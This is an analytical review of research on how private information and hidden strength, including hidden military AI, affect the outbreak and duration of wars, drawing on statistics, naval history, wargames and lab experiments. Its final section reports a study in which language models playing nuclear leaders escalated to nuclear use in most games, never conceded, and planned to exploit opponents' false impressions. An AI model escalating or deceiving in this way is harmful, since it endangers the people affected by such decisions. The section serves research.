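A modest tendency of this kind could produce the whole result. Suppose secret alliances have no effect on disputes. One in ten pairs of states is hostile and has a 12 percent chance of a dispute in any year, while the rest have a 2 percent chance. Suppose also that 30 percent of the hostile pairs include a state with a secret ally, compared with 10 percent of the others. Pairs with a secret ally will then have a dispute 4.5 percent of the time, and pairs without one 2.8 percent of the time. This is almost the same gap as Bas and Schub found. Their controls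 would remove some of the difference, since neighbours, for example, are more likely to be hostile, but would not account for a government's secret intention to attack.

Missing data could bias the result in either direction. Some secret alliances never came to light, so the study counts their members as having no hidden ally. Chicago Policy Review suggests that the true effect may therefore be larger. But war can also expose secret treaties, as happened in 1917 when Russia's revolutionary government published the old regime's agreements. If pacts that led to fighting were more likely to become known, the study would overstate the effect.

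Lindsey also points out that the result is consistent with both rational optimism and overconfidence. In Bas and Schub's account, the state with the secret ally judges the odds correctly and its rival is too hopeful. But the state with the secret ally might instead expect too much of its ally. A researcher would have to check who won to tell which explanation is right.

In a 2004 study, Lai found that crises were more likely to end in war when states mobilised their forces secretly. This supports the general pattern, though it concerns a different kind of secret. The same objection is stronger here, because a government that has already decided to attack will often mobilise in secret.

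### Uncertainty that both sides share

Researchers long used a simpler measure of uncertainty, which was how evenly matched two states were. They assumed that evenly matched states were the least certain who would win, and so the most likely to fight by mistake. Using this measure, Reed (2003) found that uncertainty and conflict were positively correlated.

Bas and Schub (2016), in *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset*, reject this measure and reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that two states' relative strength is a poor guide to how uncertain the outcome of a war would be, because other states may join in. Suppose A has 10 units of strength, B has 8, and two other states with 5 each might join either side. A's side could then have anywhere from 36 to 71 percent of the total strength. If the outsiders had only 1 unit each, the range would be 50 to 60 percent. Uncertainty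 is therefore greatest when power is spread evenly over several strong states.

*When Does War Transpire* (Chicago Policy Review, 2017) describes a study in which Bas and Schub measure uncertainty across the whole international system and in each of five regions, giving stronger states more weight. They control for distance, shared borders, type of government, rivalry and alliances. When uncertainty in the whole system rises from the 10th to the 90th percentile, the chance of a dispute falls from 15.6 to 9.7 percent, and the expected number of new disputes per year falls from about 11 to less than 1. In the regional tests, the yearly number falls to about a quarter, but the effect on the chance of a dispute is not statistically significant in some versions.

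The evidence supports the direction of this effect better than its size. The chance of a dispute falls by 38 percent in one calculation, while the yearly number of disputes falls by more than 90 percent in the other. The yearly figures also compare historical periods that differ in many ways besides the distribution of power.

Bas and Schub's explanation is that governments hesitate to start a war when they cannot predict who will join it. *Domestic uncertainty, third-party resolve, and international conflict* (2018) argues instead that uncertainty over what third parties will do can lead rivals to form inconsistent estimates of each other, and so to fight. Both could be right. A third state makes leaders cautious if everyone is equally unsure what it will do, but it can contribute to a disagreement if each side thinks it knows.

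### Why the two results are compatible

One of Bas and Schub's studies links hidden information to more conflict, and the other links uncertainty to less conflict. The findings are compatible because two states can be equally unsure who would win and still settle.

In the earlier example of A's untested drone system, A's probability of winning is equally likely to be 0.75 or 0.25, and the cost of war is 0.1 to each side. This time, B makes the offer. If neither government knows whether the system works, B offers A 0.4 of the province and A accepts. If only A knows, B would have to offer 0.65 for A to accept when the system works. B does better by offering 0.15, which A accepts only if the system does not work, so war follows half the time.

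An outside analyst would give A an even chance of winning in both situations. A measure of outcome uncertainty would therefore be the same for both, although the risk of war is zero in one and 50 percent in the other.

This also explains why studies of evenly matched states are hard to interpret. Crisher's *Inequality Amid Equality* (2014) argues that these pairs differ considerably from one another, and that uncertainty about the expected costs of fighting affects which of them come into conflict. In the theoretical model in Taylor's *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (2024), a government facing an opponent of uncertain strength concedes enough to keep the peace when the uncertainty is small and risks war when it is large. Because this result concerns one side's uncertainty about the other, it is closer to the models of hidden strength than to Bas and Schub's measure of the whole system.

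### Naval battles in the age of sail

Lindsey found a way to test for private information without measuring it. The study, whose abstract is quoted in Marginal Revolution's *British naval commanders were somewhat rational in avoiding battles* (2019), covers all British naval battles between squadrons from 1650 to 1833. It relies on the fact that an admiral in these battles, unusually, could try to sail away if he did not want to fight. A retreating fleet gave up only a patch of open sea, and navies seldom punished retreat.

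Suppose that, judging by their guns, one fleet appears to have a strength of 100 and its enemy 80. Crews and commanders also matter, so each fleet's true strength could be up to 50 higher or lower, with every value equally likely. Each admiral knows their own fleet's true strength but only the enemy's apparent strength. If battle and retreat themselves do negligible harm, an admiral will fight when the first number exceeds the second. The fleet that looks stronger will fight if its true strength is above 80, which means an average of 115 when it fights. The fleet that looks weaker will fight only if its true strength is above 100, which also gives an average of 115. When both admirals choose to fight, their fleets are therefore equally strong on average, even though one looks stronger.

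The theory predicts that the number of guns should help forecast the result of a battle when one side had no choice but to fight, but not when both sides chose to. Some fleets had to fight because they were trapped, were protecting a convoy, or had tried to flee and failed. In 1690, off Beachy Head, the Earl of Torrington wanted to avoid a French fleet that outnumbered the English and Dutch by 75 ships to 56. The Queen ordered him to fight, and he lost badly.

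Lindsey's data cover 92 battles with at least four ships on each side. Both sides chose to fight in 34 of them. In the other 58, a fleet whose share of the guns was ten percentage points higher captured or sank about 15 percentage points more of the enemy's ships. In the 34 chosen battles, the same advantage added only about one percentage point. When only one side could decide whether to fight, its net gain in ships averaged 45 percent of the enemy's fleet.

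This is the cleanest test, because poor data on guns would have weakened the forecasts for both groups of battles. It is also evidence against the objection that optimism is only delusion, since admirals who badly misjudged their own fleets should not have won so often when they had the choice.

The result for chosen battles is imprecise. Lindsey's standard errors imply that a ten-point advantage in guns could have changed the share of ships the enemy lost by anything from about −7 to +9 points. This range excludes the 15-point increase found in the other battles, but not a moderate effect. Gun numbers may also matter less in chosen battles even if neither admiral had private information. A fleet that flees or lies trapped at anchor can lose many ships once the enemy reaches it, whereas two fleets that both want to fight may damage each other and part.

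The most important limitation is that these navies were usually already at war. The study is good evidence that commanders acted sensibly on information only they had, which is a step in the argument about how wars begin. But unlike a fleet, a state usually cannot avoid an attack by leaving, and the admirals had no territory they could divide instead of fighting.

### Reconnaissance satellites

If hidden information causes conflict, a technology that exposes it should reduce conflict. Early and Gartzke (2021), in *Spying from Space*, test this with reconnaissance satellites. They study pairs of states from 1950 to 2010 and count only militarised disputes with high casualties, which are much closer to war than the outcome in the secret-alliance study. Such disputes were significantly less likely when either the potential attacker or target had satellites, and the effect was strongest when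 both did.

In an article for Good Authority shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Early and Gartzke wrote that the result holds after controlling for alliances, power and distance. A limited test suggests that commercial satellite images also reduce the risk. They wrote that President Putin might hesitate because, without surprise, Russia would need to invade on such a large scale. Russia invaded anyway, although its preparations had been visible for months. One case cannot overturn a statistical tendency, but it shows that the tendency has exceptions.

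The main difficulty is that, for most of the period, nearly all the states that owned satellites also had nuclear weapons, beginning with the United States and the Soviet Union. Nuclear deterrence could explain much of the peace between them, and the effects of the two technologies are hard to separate because the same few countries had both.

Early and Gartzke, writing for the Lowy Institute in 2021, emphasise that satellites make surprise attacks harder. This explanation also differs slightly from the one in the bargaining models, because a government can lose the chance of surprise without changing its opinion of who would win a long war. Satellites are still relevant to the models in which a state keeps its capability secret because surprise is valuable, since those models predict fewer wars when surprise is impossible.

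Satellite reconnaissance also mostly still works when the target knows about it, which is why Early and Gartzke call it "public" espionage. Each side can therefore take account of what the other can see. AI-enabled intelligence may not allow this, because a state cannot take account of an AI tracking system that its rival keeps secret.

### Measuring uncertainty itself

In *The Determinants of Uncertainty in International Relations*, Kaplow and Gartzke (2021) try to measure uncertainty about military power more directly, using published estimates of national military capabilities. Most studies treat uncertainty as given, but Kaplow and Gartzke ask what makes a state hard to assess. They expect the answer to lie partly in the state itself and partly in its strategic surroundings. The study does not address whether uncertainty leads to war. Kaplow and Gartzke presented a separate paper on uncertainty's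 role in conflict at conferences between 2013 and 2015, but Kaplow's CV does not list it as a publication.

Published estimates can show that outsiders are unsure about an army, but not whether its own government knows more.

Intelligence reports are more direct evidence of what governments believed. *Power, Uncertainty, and War Duration* (Irajpanah 2023) uses software to analyse the language of 188 National Intelligence Estimates, the American intelligence agencies' formal joint assessments. Theories of bargaining imply that adversaries of very different strength create more uncertainty than equals do, but Irajpanah finds that analysts saw at least as much uncertainty between equals. Researchers who use relative strength as a proxy for uncertainty therefore disagree even about which pairs of states should count as more uncertain.

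Schub's *Are You Certain* measures how certain leaders and advisers were in more than 850 declassified texts from 44 Cold War crises. Certainty favours peace when the evidence justifies it, but leaders often think their information is more precise than it is, and this overconfidence can make war more likely. It is most common when the officials who run diplomacy have no part in the estimates, or when leaders have no combat experience. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) examines the same overconfidence in over 60,000 assessments by nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials.

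Schub's result complicates any attempt to compare the number of secrets with the number of wars, because two governments with identical evidence may behave differently if one of them reads too much into it. The comparison could mislead even if governments were perfectly rational. In Gibilisco and colleagues' example, war was less likely when the state always learned its own strength than when it learned it only most of the time. A researcher comparing those two cases would find less war where there was more private information, even though private information causes every war in the model.

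The table compares the main results.

| Study | Comparison | Result | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bas and Schub on secret alliances | Pairs of states with and without mutual optimism caused by hidden allies | Chance of a dispute rises from 2.7% to 4.3% | States that expect a fight may seek secret allies |
| Bas and Schub on outcome uncertainty | Low and high uncertainty in the international system | Chance of a dispute falls from 15.6% to 9.7% | Does not measure private information |
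| Lindsey on naval battles | 34 battles that both sides chose and 58 others | Ten more points of gun share bring about 1 point more enemy losses in chosen battles and 15 in others | Battles usually took place within existing wars |
| Early and Gartzke on satellites | Pairs of states with and without satellites, 1950–2010 | Fewer high-casualty disputes, especially if both have satellites | Most owners also had nuclear weapons |
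| Schub on certainty | Leaders' certainty in 44 Cold War crises | Justified certainty favours peace, and unjustified certainty can favour war | Relies on what officials wrote down |

### From secret allies to secret software

No dataset yet measures hidden AI capability. The index of national capabilities used in the secret-alliance study has six components, all of which measure people, money, energy, or iron and steel, so two states with the same scores could have very different software.

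The secret-alliance study is the closest available comparison, because a secret ally adds to a state's strength without its rival's knowledge. But the ally's army was visible, so a rival that discovered the treaty could estimate what it was worth. A rival that discovers an AI targeting system still has to guess how well it performs in battle, and the owner may have to guess too. If they are equally unsure, the situation is closer to the shared uncertainty in Bas and Schub's other study, which was associated with fewer disputes.

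A secret alliance is also easier to reveal than some AI advantages. The ally's army fights just as well after the enemy learns of the treaty, so a state that fears an attack can announce the alliance and perhaps prevent a war. A state cannot safely reveal an AI advantage that depends on a flaw in the enemy's software. Such an advantage should therefore stay secret longer than an alliance, and the danger could be greater than the study implies. But an ally can double a state's strength, and few AI systems have been shown to change the odds of a war by nearly as much.

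Researchers could not quickly determine whether hidden AI capabilities make war more likely, even if governments opened their files. Suppose hidden AI had the same effect as hidden allies and raised the yearly chance of a dispute from 2.7 to 4.3 percent. A study would need about 2,000 yearly observations of pairs of rivals with hidden AI, and as many of pairs without it, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this effect at the usual significance level. With a hundred pairs in each group, collecting these observations would take 20 years, and the AI would change completely in that time. A study of wars would need far more observations because wars are much rarer than disputes.

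Lindsey's approach might give earlier results because it does not require measuring hidden capabilities. If software is becoming a large part of military power, counts of visible weapons should become worse at predicting who wins, even in battles that one side could not avoid. Researchers could check this against recent battles. The results would show how much of an army's strength outsiders fail to see, but not how often governments go to war because of that hidden strength.

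## What states learn about relative strength by fighting

If two governments go to war because they disagree about who would win, the fighting gives them evidence they could not get beforehand. In the summer of 1866, Prussia and Austria fought over which of them would dominate Germany. One battle, at Königgrätz on 3 July, settled the question, and the war ended less than two months after it began. Wagner's *Bargaining and War* (2000) points out that nearly all wars end because the two sides agree to stop, not because they can no longer fight. It therefore treats war as part of the bargaining and asks why states have to fight before they can agree. A common answer is that fighting reveals information that narrows their disagreement about relative strength, a process called convergence of expectations.

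### How battles narrow a disagreement

A's untested drone system gives it a 0.75 chance of winning a war if the system works and a 0.25 chance if it does not. As before, A puts the chance that it works at 0.8, B puts it at 0.3, and war costs each side 0.1, so there is no division of the province that both would accept. Suppose they fight, and A wins each engagement with probability 0.7 if the system works and 0.4 if it does not. Each win multiplies each side's odds that the system works by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75, and each loss multiplies them by 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. The table assumes that the engagements do not change either side's strength and that fighting on to the end would still cost each side 0.1.

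| A's record | A's estimate that the system works | B's estimate | Gap | Shares for A that both would accept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No engagements | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | None |
| 1 win, 3 losses | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.38 to 0.39 |
| 2 wins, 6 losses | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.23 to 0.36 |

After four engagements a deal is just possible, and after eight a wide range of deals would be acceptable to both sides. A's estimate of the chance that the system works is still eight times B's, but both estimates are now low, so the disagreement has little effect on what they expect from the war.

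Battles do not always bring the estimates closer together. If A won two of the first four engagements, the estimates would be 0.75 and 0.25, slightly further apart than at the start. A would win exactly two of the four 26 percent of the time if the system works and 35 percent of the time if it does not.

Battles can even prevent a deal between governments that could have settled before fighting. Suppose A had begun at 0.98 and B at 0.8, which is close enough for a deal. After A won one battle and lost three, A would be at 0.91 and B at 0.47, and no division would satisfy both. B would change its mind much more than A because it began with more doubt.

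### What a refused offer reveals

Governments also learn from how the enemy negotiates. *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev 2003) models two states, A and B, that take turns proposing a division and fight a battle whenever one refuses the other's proposal. B knows how likely A is to win each battle, but A does not. B cannot fake the results of battles, but it can use its offers and refusals to mislead A.

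One of Slantchev's numerical examples shows how much a state can learn from a battle and from a refused offer. State A thinks there is a 10 percent chance that state B is very strong rather than moderately strong. A would win a battle with probability 0.15 against a very strong B and 0.75 against a moderately strong one. Winning one battle lowers A's estimate of the chance that B is very strong from 10 to 2 percent, and losing one raises it to 27 percent. But if A makes an offer that only a moderately strong B would accept, and B refuses it, A can be certain that B is very strong. The refusal is convincing because it commits B to another battle, and a moderately strong B would rather accept the offer than fight.

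Slantchev concludes that behaviour in negotiations reveals more than battles do, and suggests that this may be why governments often avoid talks until there is an armistice. According to what he calls the principle of convergence, fighting stops being useful once it no longer provides information that would change the terms. The two sides need only agree roughly on how likely each outcome is, so a war can end long before either side is clearly beaten. In his model, wars last longer when there is more uncertainty about the enemy's strength at the start.

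Slantchev (2006) corrected a mistake in the original proof and found that a moderately strong B has less reason than he had thought to reveal its strength by making a reasonable offer. If it is patient, it makes the same unacceptable demand as a very strong B and waits for A's next offer. He says his main conclusions still hold, and that the two sides can settle before all the private information has come out.

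### Why learning can take years

If A learns so much from B's refusals and governments can exchange several offers in a day, a war over private information should end quickly. Fearon and Jin (2021), in *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, show that it does when the only secret is what the war costs B. After each refusal, A has an incentive to improve its offer at once, and B knows this. A therefore soon offers enough to satisfy even the most resolute B. Powell had reached a similar result in a 2004 model of bargaining during war, in which A makes all the offers. He also found that at least one battle may be unavoidable when B's secret is its strength.

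Fearon and Jin find that wars over hidden strength can last for years. They compare the problem to buying a used car, where the seller's willingness to accept a price suggests that the car is worth less. If B accepts a generous offer that only a weak B would take, A learns that it could do better by fighting, and it is free to go back to war. A weak B therefore has reason not to concede anything. Each side may repeat demands that it knows the other will refuse, until A has learned enough from the fighting to offer terms that even a strong B would accept. Real wars often follow this pattern, in which war aims hardly change for long periods and then serious talks suddenly begin.

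B's survival is evidence of its strength. Suppose a weak B has a 10 percent chance of collapsing in any month, a strong B never collapses, and A initially puts the chance that B is strong at 20 percent. If B is still fighting after a year, A's estimate rises to 47 percent. In the earlier ultimatum example, A made the generous offer only when the chance that B was strong was above 60 percent. Here A's estimate would not reach that point until B had fought for about a year and a half.

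A state can also have private information about its aims. *Slow to Learn* finds that bargaining and fighting together do not fully reveal how much one side wants to conquer the other.

### When the software changes during the war

The drone example assumed that all eight engagements tested the same system. Suppose instead that A installs a software update after the first four, when the estimates are 0.47 and 0.09. Both governments think there is an even chance that the update makes no difference to whether the system works. Otherwise, it is in effect a new system, and their original estimates of 0.8 and 0.3 apply. Their estimates become 0.63 and 0.19, and the gap widens from 0.38 to 0.44, so the deal that had just become possible is no longer available.

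If A again wins one of the next four engagements and loses three, the gap falls to 0.22, compared with 0.14 without the update. If A kept updating after every four engagements, always with the same results, the gap would never close, but would eventually move back and forth between about 0.13 and 0.31. In this example the gap would become small enough for a deal, but with lower costs of war or a more decisive system it might not.

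An update can also create new private information that A may not be able to share safely. A may know from testing that the new version fixes the problem, while B knows only that its estimate, based on the old version, may be out of date.

How much this matters depends on whether weapons change faster than governments learn. If new drones take months to develop, as they now do in Ukraine, A might face several generations of B's drones in the year and a half it needed to learn from B's survival. For the same reason, the reported failures of Altius drones in Ukraine may be a poor guide to how later versions will perform.

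Some battlefield evidence remains useful even when armies adapt quickly. The time an army takes to find a fault, rewrite the software and get the new version to its units may change more slowly than the software itself. After two years of war, each government might know little about the enemy's latest drone but a good deal about how long its own countermeasures usually last. That knowledge could be enough for a settlement if the outcome of the war depended more on the general pace of adaptation than on any one version of the software.

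### Fey's challenge

Fey challenges the argument so far, which suggests that more information will eventually help two sides settle. In Fey's model, A observes a skirmish before making a final offer. A's chance of winning a war is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and B knows the true figure. A wins the skirmish with the same probability as it would win the war.

Suppose each side would lose 0.1 by going to war. Without a skirmish, A demands 0.9 of the province and war follows 80 percent of the time. If A loses the skirmish, it lowers its demand to 0.7, but the risk of war rises to 84 percent because B is now more likely to be strong and A has not lowered its demand enough to compensate. If A wins, the risk falls to 67 percent.

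A is equally likely to win or lose the skirmish, so the average risk of war with a skirmish is about 76 percent, slightly lower than without one, even though one of the two results makes war more likely. But in the earlier example of intelligence reports, noisy information could raise the average risk by leading a cautious A to make a harsh offer.

Fey also proves that if the cost of war is low enough, A's record after nine skirmishes has at least a 90 percent chance of making war more likely. But at costs that low, war is already close to certain in this model, so the risk cannot rise much. The result also holds when battles change the balance of power as well as revealing it, though for a smaller range of costs. If losing a battle cut a side's chance of winning the war by a fifth, bad news would increase the risk only when the total cost of war was below 0.2, instead of 0.25. Allowing A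 to make an offer before the skirmish changes nothing, because B always refuses it.

Supporters of the learning account can reasonably reply that even in Fey's model, enough skirmishes eventually reduce the risk of war to almost nothing. They can also reply that Fey's model treats war as a single event that follows the last refusal, whereas in Slantchev's model the two sides keep bargaining as they fight, so a demand that is too harsh may lead to another battle rather than a fight to the finish. The first reply is weaker if software updates keep making old evidence obsolete, because there may then never be many relevant engagements.

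### Evidence from past wars

*Settling It on the Field* (Ramsay 2008) tests these ideas with US Army data on 379 battles in 15 twentieth-century wars. Ramsay divides the larger wars into pairs of opponents, which gives 35 pairs, and estimates the chance that fighting between each pair would end after a given battle. If battles steadily corrected false beliefs about who would win, that chance should generally increase with more days of battle. Instead, it rises over the first 30 or 40 days of battle, falls for a long time, and rises again only in the longest conflicts.

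Ramsay thinks this pattern fits a process in which states that were bluffing drop out early and more determined ones fight on. He takes it as evidence against theories in which wars result from different prior beliefs. But Fearon and Jin's model of hidden strength also predicts that settlement is unlikely for a long period and becomes more likely later. A low chance of settlement in the middle of a war may therefore mean that the two sides are still slowly learning each other's strength.

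Unexpected results in single battles seem to matter less than one might think. The estimated chance that a war ends rises from about 8 percent after a typical battle to 25 percent after the most surprising ones, but the difference is not statistically significant. The data cover mostly Western powers and Israel and leave out naval battles such as Tsushima, the 1905 battle often considered decisive in the Russo-Japanese War. The pattern over time is less certain once Ramsay controls for differences between wars and decades.

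*Learning from the Battlefield* (Weisiger 2016) uses data on when soldiers died in every interstate war in the Correlates of War list, a standard catalogue, and covers far more wars than Ramsay does. Weisiger argues that settlement becomes more likely after more extensive fighting, and that a country is more likely to make concessions when its battlefield results have worsened. Short bursts of intense fighting do not have this effect. These findings support the learning account more clearly than Ramsay's do.

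Weisiger also finds that governments sometimes learn by replacing their leaders, especially in autocracies. New leaders with no political ties to whoever started the war are more likely to take power when the war is going badly, and more likely to end it. A leader who can't be blamed for the war may find it easier to admit that the original estimate was wrong, so the evidence can be clear for some time before a government acts on it.

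In *Logics of War*, which combines statistics on two centuries of wars with nine case studies, Weisiger finds that leaders who wrongly expect an easy victory usually discover their mistake quickly and with fairly few casualties. If this also holds for military AI, overconfidence about it would tend to cause short wars, and the longest and most destructive wars would need another explanation.

None of these studies directly measures what governments believed from one battle to the next. A war might end after heavy fighting because the two sides have learned from it or because it has destroyed so much. In Slantchev and Leventoğlu's explanation, destruction makes peace possible even though neither side has private information.

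### Whether smaller clashes could teach as much

In the drone example, four engagements would bring the two governments close enough for a deal between 65 and 74 percent of the time. If they could stop after those four, they might avoid most of the losses of a war. Governments can also learn from other countries' wars while losing almost nothing themselves. Fey mentions the European officers who observed the American Civil War, and the 1982 air battles over Lebanon, which observers treated as a test of American aircraft against Soviet ones.

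A limited clash is a poor test of a secret weapon because a state can choose not to use it. Slantchev and Ramsay treat battles as evidence that a state cannot manipulate, since an army cannot fight better than it is able to, but a state can still hide its strength by fighting below its ability. In a skirmish over a border post, A has little reason to use an AI targeting system that B could learn to jam. If A loses without it, B may conclude that A is weak and demand more. B learns little from winning if it suspects that A is holding something back. A government fighting for its survival is much more likely to use everything it has.

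Clashes can also make later wars harder to end. Using wars between 1846 and 1985, Long argues in *Time Present and Time Past* that a history of armed conflict between two states makes their next war longer, because the people whose support leaders need become more set on military victory and accept a narrower range of settlements. Smith and Stam predict that disputes are less likely to lead to war after a long war. The two claims are compatible, since a past war might make another war less likely but also prolong it if it happens. A brief skirmish might leave the resentment that Long describes without revealing much about relative strength.

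## Evidence from wargames and experiments

In an experiment, researchers can give one group information that they withhold from another and compare what the two groups do. They cannot do this with past wars, because they cannot change what the governments knew. The drawback of experiments is that players face no real consequences for their decisions.

### The CSIS wargames

The experiment most relevant to the hypothesis about AI took place in early 2023 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two tabletop exercises with 29 players, all with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players made decisions for Green, a fictional nuclear power whose ally Orange has a maritime dispute with Purple, another nuclear power.

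CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups, whose briefings differed only in the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI. One group was told what Purple's AI could do and that it was as capable as Green's. The other group knew that Purple had military AI, but not how capable it was or how Purple used it.

The game had three rounds. In the first, each player chose three responses to the crisis from a list of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. In the second, Purple fired missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing four of Green's military advisers. In the third, Purple launched large conventional strikes on Orange and Green, hitting Green's early-warning radars and bomber bases, and threatened to use nuclear weapons. The players did not know that Purple was following a script and would escalate whatever they did.

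| What CSIS compared | Purple's AI known | Purple's AI unknown | Significant difference? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Types of response to the crisis | Most players combined several | Most players combined several | No |
| Strength of response to the crisis | 36% of choices at level 3 of 6 | 60% of choices at level 3 of 6 | No |
| Part of Purple's military network to attack | More interest in decision-making systems | More interest in weapons | No |
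| Perceived risk of nuclear escalation | Similar | Similar | No |
| Military response to the large strikes | Limited strikes | More aggressive, but not nuclear | Yes |

CSIS interprets the level 3 choices as probing, meaning moves firm enough to test Purple's capabilities and resolve. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest options 10 times, compared with 4 times for those who did not. In the third round, the players who did not know argued for escalating to de-escalate, and CSIS suggests they were using force to make up for their lack of intelligence on Purple. If real governments did the same, hidden AI capabilities could make a crisis more violent even if nobody misjudged who would win.

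The evidence for this is weak. The probing percentages imply about 77 choices in total, although 29 players choosing three options each would have made 87. If every choice were independent, a gap this large at a level picked in advance would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time. But the gap could have appeared at any of six levels, and the choices may not have been independent, because each player made several and discussed the crisis with a group that one persuasive person could have swayed.

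The significant result may also be due to chance. CSIS reports at least six comparisons, counting the nuclear-risk ratings in the second and third rounds separately. If ignorance of Purple's AI had no effect and the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be 26 percent.

The null results are just as uncertain. If the share of players choosing some option rose from 25 to 50 percent, an experiment with 14 or 15 players in each group would miss the change about 70 percent of the time. The experiment therefore cannot support CSIS's broader conclusion that AI capabilities do not change how players manage a crisis.

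The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of uncertainty from that of pessimism about the military balance. Players who knew about Purple's AI knew that it was no better than Green's, while the others may have feared that it was better and acted more aggressively for that reason. CSIS recommends adding groups that face different levels of AI capability and recruiting more players, including more from outside the United States. Adding a group that is uncertain about some other weapon would also help show whether uncertainty about AI has a larger effect than uncertainty about other weapons.

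Even a larger version of this game could not show whether hidden AI capabilities make war more likely, because the war was part of the script. Purple had no secrets to protect and could not accept a settlement. The game tests how people respond to a rival they cannot assess, which is only part of the hypothesis.

Games with people on both sides can produce misunderstandings that games with scripted opponents cannot. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a simulated crisis in which the American team meant to signal restraint but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. The misunderstanding was about intentions, not AI. *Seeing the future of AI* (Axios, 2025) reports that in a role-playing game about the race to build advanced AI, governments that believe they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader. This looks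 more like a commitment problem than a dispute over relative strength, because the attackers fear what the leader will do once it is ahead.

CSIS has since run a game in which members of Congress weighed responses to simulated AI-enabled Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure (DiMolfetta 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). Such exercises can show which options officials consider. To measure the effect of not knowing a rival's AI capabilities, an exercise would also need a comparison group that knew them.

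### Bargaining in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments trade realism for control. The players are usually students bargaining over small sums of money, but the experimenter knows exactly what each player knows.

Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, tested private information and the commitment problem separately. The commitment problem made conflict much more frequent, but private information made no significant difference when power was about to shift between the players.

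This is evidence against the private-information account, but the condition about shifting power limits how widely it applies. An expected shift in power is itself a reason to fight, so many pairs may have fought with or without secrets. Hidden information might matter more between rivals whose relative power is stable. The result is most relevant to a race in which one state expects to fall behind, where it suggests that better intelligence about a rival's AI might prevent few wars.

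In *Belief Updating in Sequential Games of Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, Tingley and Wang (2010) asked 96 students what they believed about their opponents while they played a two-player game. One player decides whether to challenge the other, who can concede or resist. If the other resists, the challenger must fight or back down. Each player knows only their own payoff from fighting. A challenger who backs down loses 0.1 in some sessions and 0.3 in others.

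The table gives the results from their paper's supplementary material. The last two rows show the product of the three rates, first for the students and then for perfectly rational players.

| | Backing down costs 0.1 | Backing down costs 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Players who challenged | 78% | 71% |
| Opponents who resisted a challenge | 74% | 70% |
| Challengers who fought after resistance | 83% | 91% |
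| Pairings that ended in a fight | 48% | 45% |
| Prediction of the theory | 50% | 46% |

The students fought about as often as the theory predicts, but these rates do not measure how often private information causes war. Both versions of the game included private information, so the experiment could not show how often the students would have fought without it. The players also could not divide the prize, and each gained 0.5 on average from a fight, as much as from the other's concession, which left many of them with no reason to avoid fighting.

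The students' beliefs are more informative. When the penalty for backing down was 0.3, opponents who resisted had an average private value for fighting of 0.86, but challengers guessed 0.64. Opponents who conceded averaged −1.88, and challengers guessed −1.36. Challengers adjusted their beliefs in the right direction both times, but not by enough. Players who faced a challenge were more accurate, guessing that their challengers' value averaged 0.77 when it was 0.75.

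Fey and Ramsay argue that an enemy's readiness to fight should make a government less confident. If leaders learn as little from resistance as these students did, some mutual optimism could survive until the fighting starts. But the hidden information in the game was resolve, not strength. An opponent's private value did not affect what the challenger would get from a fight, so challengers had little reason to think about it apart from a small payment for accurate guesses. They might have thought more about an opponent's hidden strength, which could make them lose.

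Governments also decide in groups. Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel (2025), in *Team Equilibrium in Crisis Bargaining Games*, compare a crisis to poker, where a player risks a loss hoping that the opponent will fold. They varied the payoffs, group sizes and voting rules, and found that behaviour departed from the standard theory. Results from students playing alone may therefore be a poor guide to how a cabinet would behave.

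A laboratory experiment could test the bargaining mechanism behind the AI hypothesis fairly cheaply. Pairs of players would divide a prize or fight for it, and one player's chance of winning would depend on an untested system. In some pairs both players would know whether the system worked, in others neither would, and in the rest only its owner would. The bargaining models predict more fights when only the owner knows. If hidden information raised the share of pairs that fought from 20 to 40 percent, the experiment would need about 80 pairs in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. It would test whether people bargain as the models predict, but it would not measure how much real AI systems change the odds of a war.

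### Overconfidence

Players can also disagree about who would win even when neither side has secrets. In wargames that Dominic Johnson and colleagues reported in 2006, players tended to expect to do better than they did, and the more overconfident among them were more likely to attack. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, a large study of military and civilian officials, found that they were overconfident too.

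Johnson and colleagues did not assign confidence at random, so their overconfident players may have attacked for other reasons, such as a taste for risk. Their result still suggests that overconfidence, rather than private information, could explain any link between military AI and war. Governments may overestimate a new system that has little record in battle, which could lead to war even if neither side had hidden the system from the other.

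### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can run far more simulated crises with language models than with officials. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

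At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

The outcome of some games depended on one model misjudging another's resolve. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was usually restrained and lost every time it played another model. In games with a deadline, it won 75 percent of the time, partly because its opponents took its earlier restraint to mean it would not escalate. Gemini twice predicted that GPT-5.2 would not use nuclear weapons just before a nuclear attack ended the game.

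Payne also built a kind of private information into the games. An action could accidentally turn into a more extreme one, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident. This happened in 86 percent of the games. The models sometimes planned to exploit the false impression an accident created, as when Gemini reasoned that one had made it look more willing to take risks than it was. But accidents could happen in every game, so the results do not show how much less the models would have escalated if both sides had known the truth.

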